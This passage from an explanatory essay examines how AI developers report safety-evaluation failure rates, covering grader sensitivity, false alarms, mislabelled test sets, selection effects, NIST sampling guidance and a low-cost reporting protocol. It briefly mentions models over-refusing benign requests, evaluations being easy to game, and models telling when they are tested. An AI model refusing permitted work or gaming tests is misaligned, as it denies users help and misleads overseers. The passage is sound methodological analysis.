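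OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gave no new estimate of how common these conversations are. It reported that safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases in long conversations "improved by 50%", but it did not give the rates before and after, so the figure could mean two things. If the share of safe replies rose by half, the old share was at most two thirds, and the earlier system failed at least a third of these tests. If unsafe replies fell by half, the earlier failure rate could have been any size.

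The same update describes short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to another. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. An average does not give a failure rate. If the scale starts at 1, the same average could result from about a sixth of the notes getting the lowest score and the rest being perfect, or from every note scoring 4 or 5.

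*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. If OpenAI updates the 2025 estimates in that report, it could also include the detector's error rates and recalculate the old figures with the new method.

### Failure rates in system cards

Anthropic's system cards report how often a model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.53% of single harmful requests in the Claude app, a failure rate of 0.47%. False alarms, in which the grader marks a harmless response as a failure, can only raise the measured failure rate. Sampling error aside, the model therefore failed on fewer than 1% of these requests as long as the grader caught at least about half of the failures.

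A claim that the failure rate is below 0.5% is less secure, because it holds only if the grader caught at least 94% of failures or false alarms offset enough of those it missed.

Mislabelled test requests can distort a very low failure rate, as a faulty answer key can. If 0.4% of the requests in a "harmful" test set are actually benign, a model that correctly helps with all of those benign requests may appear to fail on at least 0.4% of the set. Mislabelling also distorts over-refusal rates, since a model that correctly declines a harmful request in the "benign" set would appear overcautious.

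The failure rate on harmful requests also does not measure how often users receive harmful replies, because most users never make such requests. If one message in 1,000 were like those in the test, a failure rate of 0.47% on them would mean about one harmful reply in 200,000 messages.

Summaries often describe results in words rather than numbers. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed "very low rates of over-refusal", but also some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the harmlessness results as mixed compared with Mythos 5. Readers need the counts behind such phrases to compare them with a noise floor. Even without the counts, a mixed result is still a reason not to combine the tests into a single claim that the new model is safer.

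According to the summary for Claude Opus 5, the model produced "fewer failed and borderline responses" than Opus 4.8 in a new test on election integrity. Anthropic deserves credit for mentioning borderline responses, but a combined total can fall even if clear failures become more common. For example, if failures rose from 5 to 10 while borderline responses fell from 45 to 20, the total would fall from 50 to 30. Separate counts, like the lower and upper rates for the pharmacy chatbot, would show which had changed.

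The results also depend on which product the developer tested. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). The claude.ai system prompt included safety instructions, and updates to it also largely dealt with the regressions in Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rates from the Claude app may therefore not apply to a company's product that uses the API with its own instructions.

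OpenAI also warns readers not to apply its test results to ordinary use. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which accompanied the October 2025 estimates, explains that OpenAI built its new mental-health and emotional-reliance tests around cases that existing models handled poorly. Failure rates on these tests are high enough that a small share of false alarms matters little. The tests can show large improvements on difficult cases, but not that the failure rate in ordinary conversations is below 0.1%.

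Choosing cases in this way can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose a model gives a bad reply to certain prompts half the time, and testers select 100 prompts on which it has just done so. If they run the same model again, it will fail on about 50. Failures will seem to have halved, although the model hasn't changed. Testers can mostly avoid this by running both models afresh, preferably on cases that neither model helped to select.

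Zhang and colleagues disclosed more about the judge, reporting a 78% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate for Claude's assessments of its own conversations. Readers can therefore calculate that about 44% of flags would be correct if 1% of conversations were harmful, and about 7% if 0.1% were. Self-assessment has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so some flags that the reference classifier rejected may be correct.

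### What current guidance asks for

Anthropic's November 2026 guide to building strong safety evaluations recommends how to design, run and report them. According to the guide, evaluation results also help determine which safeguards a model needs and what further safety training should focus on. The guide warns that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

In its guidance on wellbeing evaluations, Anthropic asks researchers to calibrate automated graders against expert labels, report how well the two agree, and read a sample of transcripts by hand. It also recommends considering a different model as the grader, and lists letting a model grade itself or a related model as a common fault. These are good requirements, but agreement alone isn't enough to determine the noise floor for rare failures, so researchers would also need to report sensitivity and the false-alarm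 rate separately.

The same guidance suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for simpler, single-turn tests. By the rule of three, a test with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3% with 100 items and 0.3% with 1,000, even with a perfect judge. These sizes are reasonable minimums for a general evaluation but too small to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

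OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits that search for bad behaviour. It discusses the strengths and limits of each, including whether tests reflect real use and whether models can tell that they are being tested. Only monitoring and Deployment Simulation can directly estimate how often a failure occurs in ordinary use, and their estimates depend on the accuracy of their graders. An audit can prove that a dangerous behaviour exists, but the number of cases it finds is not a failure rate because the auditors were looking for them.

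The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) focuses on sampling error. Its *New Report*, which announced the publication AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because the test contains only some of those questions.

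Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts ten times each without a failure. The 10,000 answers are strong evidence about those 1,000 prompts. But if some kinds of prompt make the model fail every time, the repeats add no evidence about prompts outside the test, and the upper limit on the failure rate for the wider population of prompts is still about 0.3%, not 0.03%.

NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST tried them on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and they often gave more precise estimates than simpler methods. They can also help testers find questions that may be faulty, because faulty questions can appear unexpectedly difficult.

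The announcement does not discuss errors by the judge, so testers who follow NIST's approach still need to add an allowance for them.

### The cost of full reporting

Developers can reasonably object that full reporting takes too much work for routine tests. For the pharmacy chatbot, the first two pharmacists each read 11,600 replies, including the hidden test items, which takes about 390 hours in total at a minute per reply. A developer that tracks 20 kinds of failure and changes its judges often could not repeat this work for every test. Many routine tests exist only to warn engineers that something has changed, and a rise in the raw flag rate can do that without an accurate failure rate.

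But most of the entries in the specimen cost almost nothing to report. The developer already knows the standard, the judge's version, the sample size and the number of flags. Only the human labels are expensive, and a much smaller set can still be useful. A minimum version could have five steps:

1. Publish the standard, the judge's version, the sample size and the raw count.
2. Read 100 randomly chosen flags and report how many are failures, unclear and acceptable.
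3. Read 300 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and report any failures.
4. Run the judge on 50 known failures that nobody used to tune it, and report how many it catches.
5. Call the result an observed rate, and list any error rate that remains unmeasured as unknown.

One person could read the 400 outputs in about seven hours. For the pharmacy chatbot, the sample of flags would contain about 12 clear failures. Confirmed failures would then be about 0.06% of all replies, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to 0.10%. If the judge caught 43 of the 50 known failures, its sensitivity would be 86%, and the estimated failure rate would be 0.07%. Combining the ends of the intervals gives a range of about 0.03% to 0.14%.

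This range is nearly as narrow as the full version's, but it depends on the 50 known failures being as hard to catch as the real ones. The 300 unflagged replies are only a weak check on that assumption, because even if none of them is a failure, missed failures could still amount to 1% of replies. So the minimum version gives good evidence that at least 0.03% of replies are failures, provided the reviewer judges them correctly, but much weaker evidence that the rate is below 0.14%.

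Better sampling could further reduce the effort reviewers need to find failures. OpenAI describes a method called LASER, which combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful data for a safety evaluation. A failure rate estimated from such a sample still has to account for each output's chance of being selected.

A developer can save the full review for results that support a release decision or a public safety claim, and repeat it when the judge or the standard changes. Between full reviews, the minimum version is enough to show whether a sudden rise in flags comes from real failures or false alarms.
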